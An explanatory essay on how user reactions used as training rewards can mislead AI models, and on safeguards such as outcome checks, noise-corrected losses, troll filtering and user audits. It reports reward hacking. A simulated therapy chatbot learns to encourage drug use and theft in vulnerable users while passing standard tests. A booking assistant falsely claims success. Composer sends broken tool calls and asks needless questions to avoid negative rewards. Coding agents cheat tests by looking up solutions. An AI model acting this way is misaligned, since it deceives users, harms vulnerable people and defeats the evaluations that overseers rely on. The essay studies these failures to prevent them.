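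In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted by things like drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward such encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

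Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. If software records sarcastic complaints as praise, a model might similarly learn to make less effort for the users who write them. It would need to recognise those users from earlier messages, and nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

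Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then discouraged more users from booking, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones. Slightly harmful responses earned higher ratings than harmless ones, so the model's responses became more harmful.

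These results depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't represent real users in general, and that another of their settings, in which users ask whether to try something harmful, is unrealistic. But they argue that a small exploitable minority would be enough to cause the problem. The GPT-4o update supports the milder part of their warning, since user approval seems to have helped make a real product sycophantic. There is no comparable evidence that a product has learned from feedback to single out vulnerable users, although the experiment suggests that ordinary tests would miss this behavior.

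### Hearts and needless goodbyes

Meta tried a similar reward on real users. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they considered the sentiment of a heart unambiguous, and partly because people who left hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Hearts were more strongly linked to continued use than thumbs-up were.

A heart shows that the user liked a response, but not what they liked about it. The absence of a heart shows even less. The training data for the reward model labelled a response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Since only about 0.1% of messages receive one, nearly all the zeros came from users who hadn't reacted. Han and colleagues added examples with hearts to bring their share of the data to 10%, but a zero could still mean the user felt anything from delight to disgust.

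Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on predicted hearts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They compared the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
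| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from users. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% rise in hearts is small in absolute terms because hearts are very rare. If 10 in every 10,000 messages normally receive a heart, the most heavily trained version would have received about 13.

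People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model therefore gave goodbyes higher scores, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. In one conversation, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it kept saying goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a question about half as often as the original.

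The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. They appeared in about 2.1% more of the responses, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, most likely the tone, which Han and colleagues found had become "more positive and bubbly". Unlike the goodbyes, which exploited a loophole, the cheerfulness was closer to what the reward was meant to encourage. Users did like it, but the responses also became less helpful, so hearts are a poor target on their own.

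Meta could not have spotted the problem from the number of hearts, which was rising. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes by reading responses, then counted how often they occurred. The reward model's record was also less reassuring than it looked. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had closely tracked how many hearts users left (a correlation of 0.95). But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

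Han and colleagues limited the problem by putting less weight on hearts. They considered a weight of 0.1 a good balance, although that version still produced "bye" almost three times as often as the original. They describe completely preventing such behaviour as an open problem.

The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. As with users who praise harmful answers, sincere reactions taught the model the wrong lesson. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

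### Tasks that Composer learned to avoid

Cursor turned users' responses to Composer into a reward. The retrained model did slightly better in the live comparison and responded about 10% faster. But Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned two ways to avoid negative rewards.

Composer has to call a tool in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because invalid calls never earned a negative reward.

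Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. Suppose that, on a hard task, a model makes a real attempt 95% of the time and sends a broken call 5% of the time. Most of the real attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

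Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but Cursor's reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and it began to make far fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

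The users' replies might not have revealed the problem, because people have no reason to sound annoyed when they answer a reasonable question. After the fifth question, a user might write "Great, another question", which would be recorded as praise if taken literally. Cursor reports no such case, and neither loophole depended on misreading users' replies. In both, Composer avoided situations where users could give it a bad result.

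Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations. People who want their work done will object to cheating, so each attempt produces something like a bug report. This argument is reasonable if the software interprets the objection correctly, but recording a sarcastic complaint as praise would reward the cheating.

Such loopholes also occur without user feedback. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and automatic tests checked the result.

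### Angry reactions that counted as approval

Facebook's news feed ranks posts instead of writing responses, but it also infers users' preferences from their reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used internal documents to show that, from 2017, each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction counted as five likes in the ranking. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like", so the post must have made a greater emotional impression.

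Facebook gave all its new reactions the same higher weight, so an angry click helped a post as much as a heart did. This was a mistake because Facebook was measuring how strongly people felt and ignoring whether the feeling was good or bad. Mark Zuckerberg even encouraged users to click "angry" when they disliked something, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline singles out anger, which is a fair point about Facebook's intentions.

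The "haha" reaction is probably the closest of these to sarcasm, because people can use it to laugh at a joke or mock the person who posted. Facebook's researchers found that "haha", "wow" and "angry" appeared more often on toxic posts and misinformation. The published figures don't show how many laughs were mocking.

According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would have added only about 3% as much to posts' scores as the likes did. They did harm because they were concentrated on certain posts. Misread sarcasm likewise does most harm when some responses attract much more of it than others.

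Facebook employees suspected the problem early, and one asked whether the weighting would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. BlenderBot had a similar problem when Pang and colleagues chose its responses for how likely they were to get any reply.

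Facebook was slow to act on this evidence. In 2018 it had cut the weight of each emoji reaction to four likes, but in 2019 it turned down proposals to treat anger differently. In 2020 it reduced every emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. Nieman Lab (2021) noted in its summary of the documents that user activity, the measure Facebook cared about, stayed the same.

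### Cheerful replies to unhappy customers

The well-known examples of companies' Twitter accounts seeming to miss sarcasm are not clear cases of software misreading it. In one, a customer had been left in tears by United Airlines and rebooked on a flight the next morning. The customer tweeted sarcastic thanks for the chance to watch a 1994 episode of *Frasier*, and United replied with lyrics from the show's theme song. *Customer service on Twitter*, a blog post about the exchange, assumes that an employee wrote the reply. The employee may even have noticed the sarcasm and tried to play along.

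American Airlines made a plainer mistake in February 2013, when it thanked a man for his support after he had attacked its merger with US Airways. Business Insider's *American Airlines Will Respond To Every Tweet* (2013) called this a "robo-tweet", but the airline says in PR Daily's *American Airlines responds to every tweet with original, non-scripted answers* that it never scripts its replies. The man had insulted the airline openly, so a correct reply did not require understanding irony.

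Digiday's *5 of the biggest bot fails by brands on Twitter* includes a tone-deaf reply from Bank of America to an activist whom police had chased away from one of its buildings. The bank denied that a bot had written the reply. In several other examples, people tricked automated accounts into posting something offensive, such as lines from *Mein Kampf* in a Coca-Cola campaign. None of the examples involves software that mistook sarcasm for praise.

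Even a confirmed case of a cheerful reply to a sarcastic customer would be weak evidence about training. The reply embarrasses the company, but it doesn't make later replies worse unless the company also uses the customer's message as a reward in training.

### Why are there no reports of reversed rewards?

One possible reason is that sarcasm could affect the training of only a few products. Thumb ratings and hearts don't depend on the wording of a reply. Cursor's reward might depend on it, since the reward comes from users' responses, but Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether these include written replies. Other companies may train on written replies without publishing the details.

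Sarcasm towards chatbots might also be rare. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports a survey in which a third of US chatbot users said they had sworn at or insulted their chatbots. But that figure includes people who have done so once in a thousand messages as well as people who do it daily. It also doesn't separate sarcasm from open abuse, which is much easier to detect, even with a simple list of swear words like Claude Code's.

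The other explanation is that nobody has looked in the right place. Researchers who study feedback rarely record irony. Liu and colleagues had no label for it, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues left apparent praise out of their 2026 experiments. Running a sarcasm detector over the praise might not help much, because sarcasm worded entirely as praise was a typical cause of failure for the system in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*.

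The samples that people have labelled by hand are also too small to show how often positive feedback is sarcastic. The 223 conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues read in 2024 contained only nine pieces of positive feedback. If a tenth of positive feedback were sarcastic, a random sample of nine pieces would contain no sarcasm 39% of the time. When a sample did contain sarcasm, the labeller would still have to recognise it.

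Companies have much more data, but their usual measures could hide the problem. If some users switched from blunt complaints to sarcasm that the software missed, the software would count fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A company that tracked only users' replies would mistake that drop for an improvement.

The failures that companies discovered had visible signs. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users, Meta's chatbot said goodbye to people who had just arrived, and Composer edited code much less often. Misread sarcasm would probably make a model slightly worse at many things, without an odd phrase or sudden change that people would notice.

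The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect. If sarcasm had badly distorted Composer's reward, for example, users would probably have kept fewer of its edits. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence against a small effect, because a company could have trained on misread sarcasm for months without its usual measures showing it.

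## Which safeguards help against misread feedback?

The most promising safeguard is to check what the user wrote against what happened to the work. A sarcastic "Perfect" looks much less like praise once the software detects that the formulas are gone. Later safeguards mostly limit the damage from replies the software has already misread, and few of them have evidence from real conversations. Researchers have partly tested troll filtering on messages to a public chatbot, but they tested loss corrections on labels they had flipped themselves. Their tests of rules for asking questions used ambiguous requests instead of ambiguous feedback.

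### Checking the reply against the work

Software that interprets a user's reply should at least be given the response it refers to. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, includes a prompt that asks a model whether a programmer's message pushes back against the agent's work. The model has to judge from the message and from what the agent had just done, "not from the tone alone", and explain which part of the agent's turn its judgment rests on. A question that expresses doubt about one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, so the model should recognize some indirect complaints. It might still miss "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?", because requests for information don't count as pushback.

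A separate judging step may catch what an assistant misses while replying. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found that many language models were better at judging whether an answer was appropriate than at writing an appropriate one. For example, models often accepted a false assumption in a question but could recognise that mistake when judging an answer. Sarcastic feedback can also contain a false assumption, as when a user writes "Thanks for the detailed answer" after a one-word reply. However, none of the tasks involved sarcasm, and Saito and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 became worse at detecting dissatisfaction when they showed it the assistant's response.

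What users do after giving feedback can help show whether they meant it. If someone writes "Perfect" and restores the old file a minute later, the software should discount the praise. This requires access to the file, and sometimes continued checking, since the user may not discover the damage until the next day. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, show that such records are practical for programming. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that links each session to the code they later committed (saved to the project's history). Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into those commits.

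Undoing an agent's work is stronger evidence that a user is dissatisfied than keeping it is that the user is satisfied. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of the agents' code survived, but Baumann and colleagues note that users may have checked it less. This code also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. A developer who rewarded everything users kept would reward some of those vulnerabilities.

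### When should the assistant ask?

An assistant that can't tell whether a user is satisfied can ask, but the question takes the user's time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "Perfect" is sarcastic, and that missing the sarcasm would waste ten minutes of the user's time. A ten-second question is worthwhile, because the expected loss is two minutes. If the chance of sarcasm is 1%, the expected loss is only six seconds, so the assistant should not ask.

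*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that makes this kind of calculation and considers whether the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards. In a test with ambiguous requests, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. OpenAI's instructions for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), also call for weighing the harm a wrong assumption could do against the user's time. They suggest stating minor assumptions that the user can correct instead of asking about them.

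People don't necessarily mind useful questions. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) rated their satisfaction at 5.3 on average when the assistant asked clarifying questions and 4.9 when it didn't. With the questions, they also felt less need to double-check its responses, although their trust in it did not change significantly. But those questions helped the assistant understand what people wanted, and asking users whether their thanks were sincere could irritate them more. *Vision* (2026) suggests letting users limit the number of questions or postpone them.

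A user's answer to a clarifying question may not help. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that people's feedback to conversational agents was often vague or too brief, even when they had noticed a problem. A specific question such as "Are the formulas in the totals column still correct?" would probably get a more useful answer than "Are you happy with this?", and it avoids asking whether the user was being sarcastic. Developers would also need to penalize questions in training, since Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

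### Giving doubtful praise a smaller reward

If software remains unsure about a reply, it doesn't have to label it as wholly positive or negative. Let *p* be the probability that praise is sincere. Sincere praise earns +1 and sarcastic praise −1, so the expected reward is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

If the software estimates a 90% probability *p* that "Perfect" is sincere, the response gets a reward of 0.8. If it then detects that the formulas have disappeared and lowers *p* to 10%, the reward becomes −0.8. At 50%, the reward is zero.

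Over many replies, expected rewards give a more accurate total than labelling every reply as praise. Suppose 100 replies each have a 70% chance of being sincere, with sincere praise scored as +1 and sarcasm as −1. Labelling them all as praise gives a total of 100, but about 70 would be sincere and 30 sarcastic, for a true total of about 40. The expected reward is 0.4 per reply, which also adds up to 40.

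This works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the replies given a probability of 70% really are sincere. If the software gave those same replies a probability of 95%, the total would be 90 instead of 40.

Sarcasm detectors are likely to be badly calibrated for chat because about half of the messages in most benchmarks are sarcastic. Suppose a detector trained on such data gives a message a 90% chance of being sarcastic, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of apparent praise in the product is sarcastic, the odds fall to 9 × (2 ÷ 98) = 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. The reward should then be 0.69, not −0.8. (This assumes that sarcastic and sincere messages look the same in both places, which they may not.)

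Even a *p* that is right on average can favour the wrong response. In the earlier example, response A satisfies 50% of users and response B only 40%, but software misreads 5% of the complaints about A and 25% of those about B as praise. If 100 users receive each response, 95% of the apparent praise for A is sincere, compared with 73% for B and 84% overall.

| How the developer labels replies | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
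|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Literally | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward, with *p* = 84% for all praise | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Expected reward, with a separate *p* for each response | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If *p* is the same for all praise, B still scores higher. The software needs evidence that praise for B is less trustworthy, such as a check of the finished file. The formula is ordinary probability, and researchers don't appear to have tested it on sarcastic feedback.

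### Correcting for a known flip rate

Developers can also correct for the software's average error rate without deciding which replies it misread. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to do this for classifiers. A loss is the penalty that training gives a model for a poor prediction. Let *L₊* be the loss if a label is positive and *L₋* the loss if it is negative. As before, *a* is the share of complaints recorded as praise and *b* the share of praise recorded as complaints. The corrected losses are

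recorded praise: [(1 − *a*)*L₊* − *bL₋*] ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

recorded complaint: [(1 − *b*)*L₋* − *aL₊*] ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*).

If *a* + *b* is below 1, these average out to the losses that correct labels would have given.

The same formulas work for rewards, with +1 in place of *L₊* and −1 in place of *L₋*. Suppose software misreads one complaint in ten as praise and never misreads praise. Recorded praise still earns +1, but a recorded complaint now earns (−1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ −1.22. Out of ten dissatisfied users, the nine read correctly contribute −11 and the one misread contributes +1. The total is −10, the same as if the software had read all ten correctly. The sarcastic user's reply still has the wrong label, but the larger penalty on the other complaints offsets it.

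Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this correction to preference pairs. If a share *ε* of the pairs is in the wrong order, their loss for a recorded pair is

[(1 − *ε*) × (loss for the recorded order) − *ε* × (loss for the opposite order)] ÷ (1 − 2*ε*).

Researchers trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews, and flipped 40% of the preference pairs at random. An automatic scorer gave reviews from the corrected method an average of 0.99, the same as for training on clean data, and reviews from ordinary DPO 0.88. If *ε* is the share of pairs that are wrong, the corrected method needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2*ε*)² times as much data to do as well as training on clean data. It needs 2.8 times as much when 20% of pairs are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

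These results depend on all complaints being equally likely to be misread, and likewise all praise. In the example with responses A and B, the software misreads 16% of all complaints. Correcting for that single rate gives A an average reward of −0.13 and B −0.07, so B still scores higher even though it is the worse response. A single rate adjusts every response's average by the same formula, which can widen the gaps but not reverse the order. With the right rate for each response, the averages are 0 for A and −0.20 for B.

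Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they made flips depend on features of the responses. With 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs flipped, the method from *Provably Robust DPO* preferred the better response in only 47.7% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. At 20% it was slightly ahead, by 61.7% to 58.6%. Their own method, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, reached 70.8% with 40% flipped. But it estimated that probability from response length, which was one of the features that determined the simulated flips, and there may be no comparable feature that predicts sarcasm.

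A small set of correctly labelled feedback can help. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reserved 5% of their training data as a clean set and flipped some of the other labels, at rates that varied between responses. Their method estimates each response's flip rates and uses them to estimate the true labels. It then adjusts the rates until the estimated labels resemble the clean labels for similar responses, and trains a reward model with the correction from *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

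An *R²* of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. On one dataset, uncorrected training scored −0.19, correcting with a single flip rate scored 0.10, and correcting with separate rates scored 0.34. Better reward models also produced safer language models in later training. The flips were simulated, but the method is more realistic for sarcasm than a fixed rate. It requires the developer to find out what some users really meant, because flip rates that vary this way generally can't be worked out from misread feedback alone.

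### Why not drop sarcastic replies?

Dropping replies that look sarcastic keeps false praise out of the training data, but it also removes complaints. Suppose a detector finds every sarcastic reply, and half of the 60 complaints about response B are sarcastic. After the developer drops them, B has 40 satisfied users and 30 complaints, for an average reward of 0.14. Response A loses only 2.5 of its 50 complaints and averages 0.03, so B scores higher than A because more of its complaints were sarcastic and therefore dropped.

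If the software recognises sarcasm, it should record a complaint, because leaving failures out of the data can raise the average success score considerably. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with abandoned sessions. The sessions they captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If a further 10% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each scored zero, including them would lower the average to 65.9.

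Some systems drop sarcastic praise without trying to detect it. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a prompt that extracts specific suggestions from users' replies and allows an empty list when a user expresses satisfaction without suggesting anything. The spreadsheet user's "Perfect" would produce no suggestions, whether or not it was sarcastic. This is much safer than treating it as praise, but the assistant learns nothing about the formulas.

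Developers could try to estimate the missing feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* does this for users who don't react, by estimating how likely each response is to draw a reaction. With simulated reactions on one dataset, this raised *R²* from 0.12 to 0.31. The method might be extended to dropped replies. However, it treats every positive reaction as genuine, so sarcastic praise would have to be removed first.

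### Limiting the damage in training

A developer can combine users' replies with other rewards and limit how much the replies count, but this helps only when another reward detects what the replies miss. Suppose a program checks the finished work and correctly gives response A an average of 0 and B −0.20, while the misread replies give them 0.05 and 0.10. A scores higher overall as long as the replies make up less than 80% of the total reward. But if the program checks only whether the duplicate rows are gone, both responses might get the same score from it, and any weight on the replies would then favour B.

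In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used user feedback as one of four kinds of reward for coding agents, along with automated tests, rubrics and evaluation by another agent. Training on user feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. This suggests that real feedback is useful, but it doesn't show that the other rewards would correct misread sarcasm.

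Those other rewards need monitoring too. When the Qwen Team relied on automated tests, agents passed 28.6% of tasks by cheating, for instance by looking up the solution. Filtering out poor tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour cut this to 0.6%, and the share of tasks they solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%.

Before release, developers should test the model on tasks where a response can please the user and still be wrong. They should check the finished files as well as users' reactions, because a live comparison that relies on the same sarcasm detector will repeat the detector's mistakes. After release, they can track how often users undo work they seemed to praise. If praise rises but users don't keep more of the work, that would be a reason to investigate.

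Developers also need an earlier version they can restore, as OpenAI had when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o. Composer's five-hour cycle could produce several new versions before anyone notices a gradual decline, so keeping only the previous one may not be enough. Past product failures make these precautions sensible, but nobody has measured how much they reduce the harm from misread sarcasm.

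### Trolls and coordinated users

Some users give false feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out such trolls. They used labels from simulated users, half of them trolls, to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. A typical troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" supplied only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

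To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They then removed individual labels that disagreed with the model, all the labels from users who disagreed too often, or both. These are the classifier's error rates on clean test data.

| Filtering method | No trolls | Typical trolls | Gaslight trolls |
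|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Blend labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Remove every wrong label (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped against typical trolls, but the best filter also removed many honest labels. Only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. Blending each label with the model's predicted probability, which is similar to giving doubtful praise a smaller reward, was gentler on honest users but less effective.

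A user who is sarcastic only about failures looks like a gaslight troll, because both seem to praise bad responses. None of the filters improved on ordinary training in that case, and most did worse. Removing every frequently sarcastic user would also discard their complaints, which are attempts to say what went wrong.

Ju and colleagues also tried two methods for detecting poor-quality messages on 527 messages from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3. Taking the user's other messages into account improved detection. They did not test whether training a chatbot on the filtered messages made it better.

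*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could use prompts and votes to insert false information into a model that others would also use. Limiting how much one account can affect training would reduce this risk, and would also stop one prolific sarcastic user from having too much influence. This limit works less well against a group that spreads its votes over many accounts. Developers can look for accounts that vote alike, but genuine users may also vote alike, as when thousands complain about the same problem after a bad release.

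### Asking users what they meant

A developer can estimate how often software wrongly reads a reply as praise by taking a random sample of the replies it read that way and asking the users who wrote them whether the response had done what they wanted. Users can judge their own conversations, as those in Saito and colleagues' data did. Hiring other people to label the replies is easier but less reliable, because readers often miss intended sarcasm.

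If 400 authors answer and 60 say they were dissatisfied, the estimated share of false praise is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. With only 50 answers, the margin would be about 10 points. A developer comparing languages, countries or age groups therefore needs a few hundred answers from each.

The share of false praise is different from the flip rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the share of false praise was 37.5%, while the flip rate was only 10%. To estimate the flip rate, the developer also has to sample replies that the software read as negative or neutral. This would also reveal indirect complaints that the software missed.

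People who decline to answer can distort the results. If 20% of apparent praise is sarcastic, and half of the sincere users answer but only a quarter of the sarcastic ones do, the audit's estimate will be 11%. Asking soon after the conversation might help, and so might a short question about the result that doesn't accuse anyone of sarcasm. Developers could also use the answers to calibrate *p* and as the clean set needed for Pan and colleagues' method.

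### Consent and privacy

Several of these safeguards need more personal data than simple training does. Checking behaviour means tracking what people do with their files, user-level filters need a history of each person's messages, and audits require contacting people about particular conversations. Someone who agreed to let a company train on their chats may not have expected these practices.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the individual's rights do not override. Companies must explain what they use the data for, and collect no more than that purpose requires. People can withdraw consent at any time, and can object if a company relies on legitimate interest. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health or political opinions, which people often mention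 to chatbots. Removing someone's messages from a dataset is fairly easy, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder.

Company policies differ and change often. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on their chats, and extended data retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed training on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. If a user who had opted out rated a response, the whole conversation could still be used for training. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default.

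Consent also affects who is in the data. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to install the logging tool and worked on public projects. Baumann and colleagues warn that these early adopters may not represent other users. If people who opt out are more sarcastic, or hint at complaints more often, an audit of those who take part will underestimate how often the software would misread everyone else.
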